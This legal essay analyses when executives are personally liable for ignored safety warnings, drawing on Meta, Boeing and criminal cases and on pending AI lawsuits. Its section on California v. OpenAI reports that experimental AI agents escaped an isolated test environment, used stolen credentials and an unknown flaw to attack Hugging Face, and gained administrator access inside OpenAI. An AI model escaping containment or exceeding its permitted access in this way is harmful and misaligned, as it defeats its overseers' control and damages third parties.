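Even if jurors believe that a chief executive dismissed a warning, they may be unable to hold her personally liable for the harm that followed. Her liability depends on who brings the case. Her company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, must usually prove that she acted in bad faith. In a few industries, prosecutors can convict an executive of a crime by proving little more than that she held the responsible job.

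### When victims sue

Officers are personally liable only for wrongs they directed, authorised or took part in. Lawyers sometimes call this the participation rule. Two 2024 rulings about Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, are the best recent guide to how a court applies the rule to the leader of a large technology company.

Hundreds of families, school districts and states have sued Meta and other companies over apps that they say hook children. In 25 of those suits, young users sued Mark Zuckerberg personally. Insurance Journal reports that they called him the "guiding spirit" behind an effort to conceal the risks and said he had ignored repeated internal warnings. Their joint complaint contained 15 theories of liability, but they used only two against him, both about concealing or misrepresenting the dangers.

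Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed those claims in April 2024 (*Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*). The plaintiffs had narrowed their case to what Zuckerberg had failed to say. Under the law of the 13 states involved, silence is wrongful only if the person had a duty to speak, which normally comes from a business deal or a relationship of trust. The plaintiffs argued that Zuckerberg had this duty because he knew far more than the public, had told only part of the story, and was famous enough to be the trusted voice of Meta. Gonzalez Rogers answered that none of the plaintiffs had ever dealt with him personally, and that basing a duty on fame would impose one on anyone the public recognised.

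AI leaders are also famous and well informed, so the same reasoning would protect one who kept her estimate of catastrophe to herself, but not one who said something false. Covington & Burling's *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss Pursuant to Rule 12(b)(6)* (2023) also addressed false statements, arguing that his remarks about safety were true or mere opinion and that the First Amendment protected his testimony to Congress. The judge did not have to decide either point.

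She let the plaintiffs try again with a different theory, that Meta had concealed the risks and Zuckerberg had taken part. They relied on his control of the company, his knowledge of the dangers, his refusal to spend more on child safety and his reassuring public statements. In November 2024 she dismissed this claim too, writing that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient". According to ZwillGen's *FTC Take Note* (2024), she thought that a rule based on control would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation" and could make Zuckerberg liable for failing to publish any unfavourable report that reached him. His public statements did not help because the plaintiffs could not point to any occasion when he had told an employee to hide something.

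The plaintiffs' best fact concerned camera filters that imitate plastic surgery. In 2020 Zuckerberg stopped a ban on them that almost two dozen experts favoured, according to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*. That looks very like a chief executive overruling a safety team. It did not help the plaintiffs because they had sued him for concealment, and allowing the filters was a product decision. If they had accused him of carelessly allowing the filters, he could hardly have denied taking part. Our families should therefore sue the chief executive for her own act of releasing the model, rather than for her whole company's silence about the memo.

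### An order to turn off the lights

California's supreme court has allowed a claim like the one the families would bring. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a burglar broke into a woman's Los Angeles condominium during a crime wave, and she put up extra outdoor lights. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to disconnect them. Because of the wiring, she had to switch off her porch light too, and that night an intruder attacked her. The court let her sue the directors personally for negligence.

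The court held that directors can be liable for careless conduct that they direct or take part in. They can also be liable if they know of a hazard under their control and carelessly fail to act, and an ordinarily prudent person who knew what they knew would have acted differently. The second rule goes further than the Zuckerberg rulings, which did not apply California law. But the association's directors ran a single housing complex and dealt with the victim themselves, and a judge might hesitate to apply the same test to someone who runs a company with thousands of employees.

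The following facts would probably have these effects in a suit over the hospital deaths:

| Fact about the chief executive | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| She signed an order releasing the model against the safety team's written advice | Enough to show participation |
| She told engineers to remove a safeguard or stop a test | Enough, if the missing safeguard or test contributed to the deaths |
| She told hospitals that the model could not affect their networks | Enough for a claim about that statement, if hospitals relied on it |
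| She received the memo and did nothing | Disputed: perhaps enough under *Frances T.*, probably not in other states |
| She refused the safety team a larger budget | Weak, unless the family can link the refusal to the failure |
| She ran the company and owned most of its voting shares | Not enough |

Proving that the executive personally participated would not be enough to make her liable. The families would also have to prove that approving the release was careless and that it caused the deaths, and she could raise every defence about forecasts, rivals and causation that the company could.

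Plaintiffs also have to know about the order before they can describe it in a complaint. Zuckerberg's accusers had to name specific acts while Meta held most of the documents. *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* (Mekelburg, 2024) reports that Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged discovery might reveal "a more active participation" by him. A family's safest course is probably to sue the company first, obtain its files, and add the executive before the filing deadline, which in California is generally two years after a death.

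### What the Meta trials changed

The later trials changed Meta's position far more than Zuckerberg's. A New Mexico judge had dropped him from that state's child safety suit in May 2024, noting that the evidence might change matters, according to Newsday. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. The $6 million award was half compensation and half punitive damages.

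Zuckerberg had to testify in Los Angeles, and the jurors did not find him credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The judge refused to overturn the verdict and later ordered him to testify at a second trial (Law360's *Meta's Zuckerberg Ordered Back For 2nd LA Social Media Trial*). In August a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that an appeals court let thousands more suits go ahead days later.

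All of these awards were against companies. A chief executive who is not a defendant can still be the most important witness, and her company may pay more if jurors dislike her answers.

### Altman and the founders of Character.AI

Gonzalez Rogers applied the same rule to two leaders of OpenAI in a dispute over its name. OpenAI had sued a company called Open Artificial Intelligence, whose founder, Guy Ravine, countersued for trademark infringement and also named Sam Altman and Greg Brockman personally. The judge let the claim against OpenAI proceed but dismissed the claims against the two men. Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed* quotes her as saying that the case against Altman amounted to an email he had received, one meeting with Ravine and a later interest in buying Ravine's rights. She gave no weight to the general claim that Altman was influential.

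An executive whose name was merely on the distribution list of a warning could rely on that ruling, but our chief executive could not, because she answered the memo and approved the release. Altman is a defendant in several pending suits over ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs will have to show what he personally decided.

Megan Garcia, the mother who sued Character.AI, also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She said they had left Google to build the sort of chatbot that Google considered too risky to release. They objected that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. All sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the founders had taken part in any wrongdoing. The same objection could come up in the hospital case, because people died in eleven states. The families could avoid it by suing the chief executive in California, where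 she works.

### When the company's own shareholders sue

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts usually set the rules when a company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, tries to recover losses from the company's leaders.

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after its employees broke the law on payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders almost nothing. He said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. He called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026). Delaware's supreme court later confirmed that directors are liable only if they never set up a reporting system or consciously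 ignored the information it produced.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a shareholders' suit go ahead because the board had no system for monitoring food safety, which was critical to a company that sold only ice cream. The company, Blue Bell, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers knew of contamination but did not tell the board, which had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving reports on the subject.

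Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They said the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed their claim to proceed. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a safety committee and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

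In 2023 another Delaware judge extended the duty to officers, in a case where McDonald's shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must watch for problems within their own areas and report serious ones upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company, so our chief executive could be personally liable if she had kept the memo from her board.

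Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards of companies whose AI systems rewrite themselves need a reporting system for safety, as Blue Bell's board needed one for listeria. It acknowledges that no court has yet held this. The argument seems sound for a frontier AI developer, because its main products are its models, but it applies only to boards that had no such system. Our developer had a safety team that wrote memos to the chief executive, though a court would also ask whether those memos went to anyone else.

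### A board that tried

The most recent test again involved Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew off the side of a 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), largely because the new safety system existed and the directors used it. Their safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

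The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own files, but most concerned ordinary business problems, such as inexperienced workers and late parts. Zurn agreed with the defence that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". To count, a warning had to reach the directors, point clearly to lawbreaking or to a disaster ahead, and resemble what then went wrong. The directors also had to know that ignoring it breached their duty.

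One warning did concern the law. Workers kept certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and according to a 2023 report to the board, efforts to stop this had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn thought this warning insufficient too, because managers were training staff and looking for the cause.

Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented the defendants, say in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the ruling shows the value of detailed records that a board was attentive. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think the ruling takes a narrower view of liability than other recent cases. The result is uncomfortable, because a board can protect itself by working on a safety problem for years without solving it. But the ruling also avoids punishing directors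 for asking to hear bad news, which matters if a frontier AI developer's board is to keep reading its safety team's reports.

### Why bad faith is so hard to prove

Suppose everyone accepts that our chief executive honestly thought the 2 per cent figure was guesswork. Her honesty alone would not defeat the families' negligence claim. A shareholder suing her for breaching her duty of care as an officer would have to prove gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. A claim under the duty of oversight would probably fail, because Delaware does not hold fiduciaries liable under that duty if they believed they were doing their job properly.

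This would change if the decision broke the law. Zurn distinguished business risks, which directors may judge for themselves, from legal duties, which they must follow. No general law required our developer to wait four months, so the decision looks like a business risk. But if the company's published safety framework promised a containment review before every release, and the chief executive knowingly skipped it, she would have caused the company to break SB 53.

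A 2025 case concerned Regions Bank, whose board took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while the company looked for ways to replace the income. According to Yim and colleagues, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that this delay could support a finding of bad faith. A judge might see similar evidence in an AI company's email saying that the containment review would have to wait until after the launch because of a competitor.

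Law professor Pierluigi Matera writes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI does not turn the duty of oversight into a negligence rule. He expects AI to change the evidence in oversight cases, with courts paying more attention to whether directors reacted to signs that their monitoring was failing. The three researchers OpenAI fired gave its safety committees a warning of almost exactly that kind.

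Before any of this comes up, shareholders must normally ask the board to sue, unless too many directors are at risk of liability to decide impartially. If our chief executive hid the memo, the directors did nothing wrong, so they can decide whether the company should sue her. In the Boeing case, the claims against 13 officers failed for this reason once the claims against the directors were gone.

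Bankruptcy removes the obstacle. After the drug company Teligent went bankrupt, the administrator who took over its legal claims sued its former leaders. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) reports that in 2025 a judge let oversight claims proceed against the directors, the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, but not against the finance chief, whose job did not include drug regulation. If an AI catastrophe bankrupted the developer, an administrator could sue its former leaders in the same way. Any money would go to the company's creditors, including the hospital families.

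### What is left for the executive to pay

Suppose a claim succeeds anyway. Several layers of protection stand between the judgment and the executive's own money.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors and officers act in good faith and on an informed basis, and do not second-guess decisions made that way. The rule applies to claims by the company, so it does not protect executives from the hospital families' claims. *Frances T.* rejected the idea that it shields directors from claims by people they injure.

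Delaware companies can also adopt a charter waiver that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for bad faith. Since 2022 the waiver can cover officers too, but not for claims brought by the company or on its behalf. Our chief executive could therefore still owe her company money for a grossly negligent decision, while a director who voted for the same release would owe nothing.

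Indemnity, a company's promise to cover its leaders' legal bills and liabilities, also protects executives. In the families' suit, the company could pay the whole judgment against the chief executive if she had acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving its interests. If shareholders sued on the company's behalf, it could generally pay only her legal costs, because any judgment would be owed to the company itself.

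Insurance fills much of that gap, as it did for Boeing's directors. Policies for directors and officers usually exclude fraud that a court has finally established. They also usually exclude bodily injury claims, so the families would have to look to the company's general liability policy, which normally covers executives for their work. Insurers in many states, including California, cannot pay punitive damages. A finding of malice would also make it hard for the company to say that the executive had acted in good faith. Punitive damages are therefore the part of a judgment that an executive is most likely to pay personally.

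These protections have worked well for board members. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in the 25 years to 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies (those who were not also managers) paid damages or settlements with their own money.

A catastrophe might remove these protections, because a bankrupt company cannot keep its promise to indemnify its executives. But the executives may then have little left to collect. Suppose our chief executive was worth $10 billion before the outbreak, 95 per cent of it in her company's shares, and the shares became worthless. If the families took the remaining $500 million, she would be ruined, but they would receive only $1.25 million for each of the four hundred deaths, about a tenth of the $13 million that a court might award.

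### Public benefit companies

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, a public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Hospital patients seem to be among those people.

The patients cannot enforce this duty, however. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company valued at $500 billion, 2 per cent would be $10 billion. Directors also satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it.

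Public benefit status mainly takes away an excuse that the chief executive of an ordinary company might use, which is that she owed it to her shareholders to launch before a competitor did. The head of a public benefit corporation is explicitly allowed to give up $300 million for the sake of strangers, so the families' lawyers could ask why she did not.

### Penalties and prosecution

Federal regulators can hold some executives liable when victims cannot. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the Federal Trade Commission can act against an individual over a company's deceptive claims if the person took part in the deception or had authority to control it, and knew the claims were false or was recklessly indifferent to their truth. ZwillGen calls this very similar to the test that the plaintiffs failed to meet in their case against Zuckerberg. It seems easier for the government to meet, because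 authority to control the deception can substitute for taking part in it, and Gonzalez Rogers found such authority insufficient. A chief executive who read the memo and then let her company advertise a model as safe for hospitals would risk personal liability.

The strictest rule for executives comes from food law. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, federal inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse and warned him by letter. The next year they found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates, but a jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that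 he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Judges have since used the rule to send people to prison. Jack and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company that caused a national salmonella outbreak in 2010. They pleaded guilty, and each received a three-month sentence, although the government did not claim they knew their eggs were contaminated.

Our chief executive would have almost no defence under such a rule. She clearly had the power to stop the release, so it would not matter that she did not believe the memo. But the rule applies only where a legislature has made the company's violation a crime of this kind, which neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act does.

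Prosecutors can use an ordinary safety statute to convict an executive without proving that he caused a disaster, as they did with Don Blankenship. He ran Massey Energy, a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. He had received daily reports of safety violations, and prosecutors said he had refused to pay for enough staff to prevent them. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for the offence, and an appeal court agreed that reckless disregard of the rules was enough for a conviction.

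Blankenship went to prison because Congress had written detailed rules for mines, inspectors had recorded each violation, and he had seen the records. In a separate suit, a Delaware judge found it conceivable that Massey's leaders had acted in bad faith by seeking profit through lawbreaking. An AI executive would be in a similar position only if her company repeatedly broke specific safety rules and she kept choosing not to pay for compliance, not if she had merely dismissed one disputed forecast.

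Without such a statute, American prosecutors would have to rely on crimes such as manslaughter, which are easier to prove against large companies than against the people who run them. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. It paid a criminal fine of about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no executives.

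### Manslaughter in England

The English offence of gross negligence manslaughter comes closer to punishing an ignored warning. Under *R v Adomako* (1994), a person commits it by breaching a duty of care and causing a death, if the jury considers the breach bad enough to be criminal. There must also have been a serious and obvious risk of death that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The defendant need not have recognised the risk, so an executive's honest belief that the warning was nonsense would not be a complete defence.

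In 1993 four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, England. Two instructors had resigned from the activity centre the year before and written to its managing director, Peter Kite, telling him to improve safety or risk having to explain a child's death to the parents. He did not act, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. An appeal court cut his three-year sentence to two. Kite ran a small company and was closely involved in its operations. When 193 people died on the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, the ferry's owner was a much larger company. The judge ended the trial of the company and most of the managers charged because the evidence did not establish enough personal fault.

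Two later cases would shape any prosecution over AI:

- **What the executive knew.** Honey Rose, an optometrist, did not look properly at images of a boy's eyes that would have revealed a fatal condition. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction, because jurors must judge the risk from what the defendant knew at the time, and not from what a proper examination would have told her. An executive who never asked for a risk estimate could use this defence. Ours could not, since she had read one.
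- **What the warning would have prevented.** In *R v Broughton* (2020), a man failed to get help for his girlfriend after she took drugs at a festival. An expert said that medical treatment would have given her a 90 per cent chance of survival. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough, because it left a reasonable doubt about whether he had caused her death. A 75 per cent chance that containment work would have prevented the outbreak could win the hospital families a civil case, but an English prosecutor relying on that figure would lose.

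English prosecutors might avoid the second problem by treating the release itself as the crime. They would then need to persuade jurors that a 2 per cent chance of disaster was an obvious and serious risk of death, and that taking it was criminal. Japanese prosecutors made a similar argument against TEPCO's executives and lost.

| Route | Fault required of the executive | Who can bring it | Who pays |
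|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' negligence suit | Carelessness, with a personal part in the wrong | Injured people and bereaved families | Usually the company or its insurer; the executive if both fail, and often for punitive damages |
| Suit for a careless decision | Gross negligence, close to recklessness | The company, shareholders on its behalf, or a bankruptcy administrator | Insurers, then the officer; directors usually owe nothing because of charter waivers |
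| Oversight suit | Bad faith | The same | Mostly insurers, and the executive if the policy excludes the conduct |
| Public benefit suit | An uninformed, self-interested or indefensible decision | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Seldom anyone, since directors can usually defend the balance they struck |
| Federal Trade Commission case | Taking part in or controlling a deception, with knowledge or reckless indifference | The commission | The company, the executive or both |
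| Responsible officer offence | Power to prevent the violation and failure to use it | Federal prosecutors, mainly in food and drug cases | The executive, through a fine or prison |
| Wilful breach of a safety statute | Knowing or reckless disregard of the rules | Federal or state prosecutors, if a statute makes it a crime | The executive, through a fine or prison |
| English gross negligence manslaughter | Extremely serious carelessness about an obvious risk of death | English prosecutors | The executive, through prison |

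## The lawsuits now testing these questions against AI companies

No court has yet decided whether the leader of an AI company is personally liable for overruling safety staff. Dozens of plaintiffs are asking a federal court in San Francisco to hold OpenAI and Sam Altman liable for roughly that reason. California and a group of nonprofits have also sued over the danger of losing control of AI systems, and Florida has since cited the same danger in a suit about how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT. None of these cases involves a catastrophe, and no plaintiff has proved the allegations at trial.

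### Tumbler Ridge: a recommendation to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two employees who reviewed the account allegedly thought she posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI closed the account and told nobody. Eight months later she shot and killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and killed herself.

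OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police, and that it learned of her second account only after the shooting. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. By November 2026 OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits from bereaved families, survivors, the school district and the province.

This is the closest real case to the hospital memo. Specialists allegedly examined a particular danger and recommended a cheap, specific step, which their superiors refused to take. The main difference is that the plaintiffs blame OpenAI for keeping quiet about a dangerous user, while the hospital families would blame the chief executive for releasing a dangerous model.

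The plaintiffs give different accounts of who refused. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, filed 30 of the suits. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that the decision was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. British Columbia's suit, filed on 21 September, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. That allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

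Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the remarks Bond reports, Kwon did not say whether Altman had taken part.

Altman's personal liability may depend on that point, because officers are liable only for wrongs they directed, authorised or took part in. If he approved this particular decision, the plaintiffs can point to the personal involvement that was missing from the case against Mark Zuckerberg. If Kwon's department made it under a general policy, Altman can argue that he merely ran the company. The complaint that blames Lehane does so "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs suspect it but cannot yet prove it. They will probably need OpenAI's internal messages to prove more.

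**Duty.** People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from a third party. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a student told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argued in October that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI and Altman replied on 18 November that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

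OpenAI is right that *Tarasoff* does not cover it directly, but a judge could extend the decision's reasoning. The plaintiffs could also argue that once OpenAI took on reviewing threats and reporting some of them, it had to do so carefully. Courts usually accept such an argument only if the defendant's carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the defendant's help. Closing the account may have increased the danger slightly, if it left OpenAI unable to see what she was planning, but that would be hard to prove.

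British Columbia alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). To prove causation, however, plaintiffs must show that the call probably would have prevented the shooting, which is a higher standard. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the police would have investigated, a 70 per cent chance that they would then have found grounds to intervene, and an 80 per cent chance that intervening would have stopped an attack eight months later. Multiplying the three gives about a 45 per cent chance that the call would have prevented the shooting, so the plaintiffs would lose even though each step was likely.

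In *Tarasoff*, the therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. The therapist's superior then ordered that nobody take further action to confine him. The student killed the woman about two months later.

**Speech.** OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. That argument does not fit the main claim well, because the plaintiffs object to OpenAI's failure to make a phone call. It is a better answer to the claim in the families' April suits that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting through what ChatGPT told the shooter.

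British Columbia has an additional problem because its losses are mostly public spending. It wants money for a replacement school, mental health care and other recovery costs, as well as an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. California courts have generally not let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary. The province could also face the objection that its loss was purely financial, the same objection that would defeat the pharmacy in the hospital case.

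### Where the Tumbler Ridge suits stand

In September, OpenAI made its first attempt to end the suits, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them because the shooting involved the province's police, mental health services, gun regulation and schools, Weichel reports. That list also suggests whom OpenAI might blame at a trial. The plaintiffs answered in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

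The court has since ruled against OpenAI on a different issue, ordering the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy, and set 8 December for the release. Advice on making weapons and some identifying details will stay sealed.

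The conversations should show what OpenAI's reviewers saw, and perhaps whether Van Rootselaar named a victim or a place. The company's threshold will look more reasonable if her messages were vague, but if they were explicit, its lawyers will find it harder to call the decision a difficult judgment. Either way, jurors would read the messages knowing what she did later. Corley does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the suits can proceed.

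### California v. OpenAI: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. OpenAI said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

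Rob Bonta, the attorney general, sued on 16 November in a state court in San Francisco. His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and gives several reasons:

- OpenAI had been warning about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards in experimental models that it builds into its public ones.
- In the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had got out and were misusing other people's computing resources.

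In a suit for damages, it would matter a great deal whether a company missed a warning sign or ignored it. A company that missed the sign may have monitored its systems carelessly, but one that saw it and carried on may have been reckless. The complaint leaves both possibilities open, and the state will need OpenAI's monitoring records to show which happened.

Bonta's description of the danger is about as general as a court is likely to accept. A model that can hack may attack somebody if it is tested without its usual safeguards in an environment with known weaknesses. That description covers what happened and points to precautions such as a stronger test environment and constant monitoring.

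OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing could support the claim, but only escapes before the July attack would help show that the company should have foreseen it. Later escapes matter more to the case for a court order, because they suggest that the danger is continuing. The dates matter in the same way for the similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since July. According to the complaint, these include attacks on a foreign government's health databases and one that gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

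OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. His first point is a version of the argument from industry custom, and it could backfire because OpenAI can hardly call a problem unforeseeable if every lab had identified it.

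The state is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. In California, unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Neither claim requires a death or an injury. The warnings would still be important, because the state says OpenAI misled the public about safeguards it knew were inadequate. Knowledge was also crucial in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

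Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. He also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law. Courts have often counted one violation for each person misled. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

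A judge would decide these claims without a jury and have to explain the decision in writing, which could produce the first detailed ruling on what reasonable containment of an AI model involves. Later victims of an OpenAI model might be able to rely on the judge's findings, though a court could refuse to let them. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing it, so this may be the only court that ever examines the attack.

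The complaint names no executive. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls and "Does 1–100", placeholders that California plaintiffs use for people they may identify later. Bonta could therefore add an executive if the documents showed that one had personally approved the tests despite a warning. For now he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, an allegation too general to make any individual liable.

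### A request to stop before a disaster

Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked another San Francisco judge to freeze development of the most advanced AI models. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

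The warnings in this case come from the defendants themselves. Besides the remarks by Altman and Elon Musk, the complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's amended prospectus, which says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

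The defendants can hardly deny saying these things, but the quotations do not show which law, if any, they broke. The suit rests entirely on the unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it alleges that five practices are unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. To show that a practice is unlawful under this statute, a plaintiff has to identify another law that prohibits it, and no American statute bans either of those two practices. The nonprofits may do better by arguing that the practices are unfair, because that test is vaguer and gives the judge more discretion.

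The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use the unfair competition law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it allowed a doctors' group to sue because it had used staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could argue that they have likewise diverted resources to deal with AI. Even if they can sue, a judge may decline to rule under this statute when doing so would mean setting complex economic policy, as a freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers surely would.

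Unlike a negligence suit after a catastrophe, a court order issued beforehand would not require collecting trillions of dollars from a bankrupt company or judging the developers with hindsight. But judging without hindsight helps the defendants. In the drawbridge experiment, students were much more willing to require the precaution after a flood than before one.

The remedy is also the most drastic one available. The Tokyo High Court demanded strong evidence for a similarly drastic step, closing a nuclear plant, and a California judge might well do the same, though not bound by that court's reasoning. The nonprofits would have a better chance with a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking-capable models without continuous monitoring. The July attack gives good grounds for such an order, at least against OpenAI.

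### Florida's claim against Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, which Bond describes as the first state lawsuit against the company. The state alleges that they failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and marketed it as safe and reliable, even for children. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

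Because this is a consumer protection case, Florida may find it easier to hold Altman personally liable than the Tumbler Ridge families will. State law requires Florida's judges to give great weight to federal decisions on deceptive business practices, and under the federal test an executive can be liable for a deception he knowingly allowed and had authority to control. Altman has often spoken about ChatGPT's safety himself, so the state may not need to rely on his authority alone. A win would show that he had misled customers, but not whether he was careless towards strangers, such as the hospital patients, who had never seen an advertisement.

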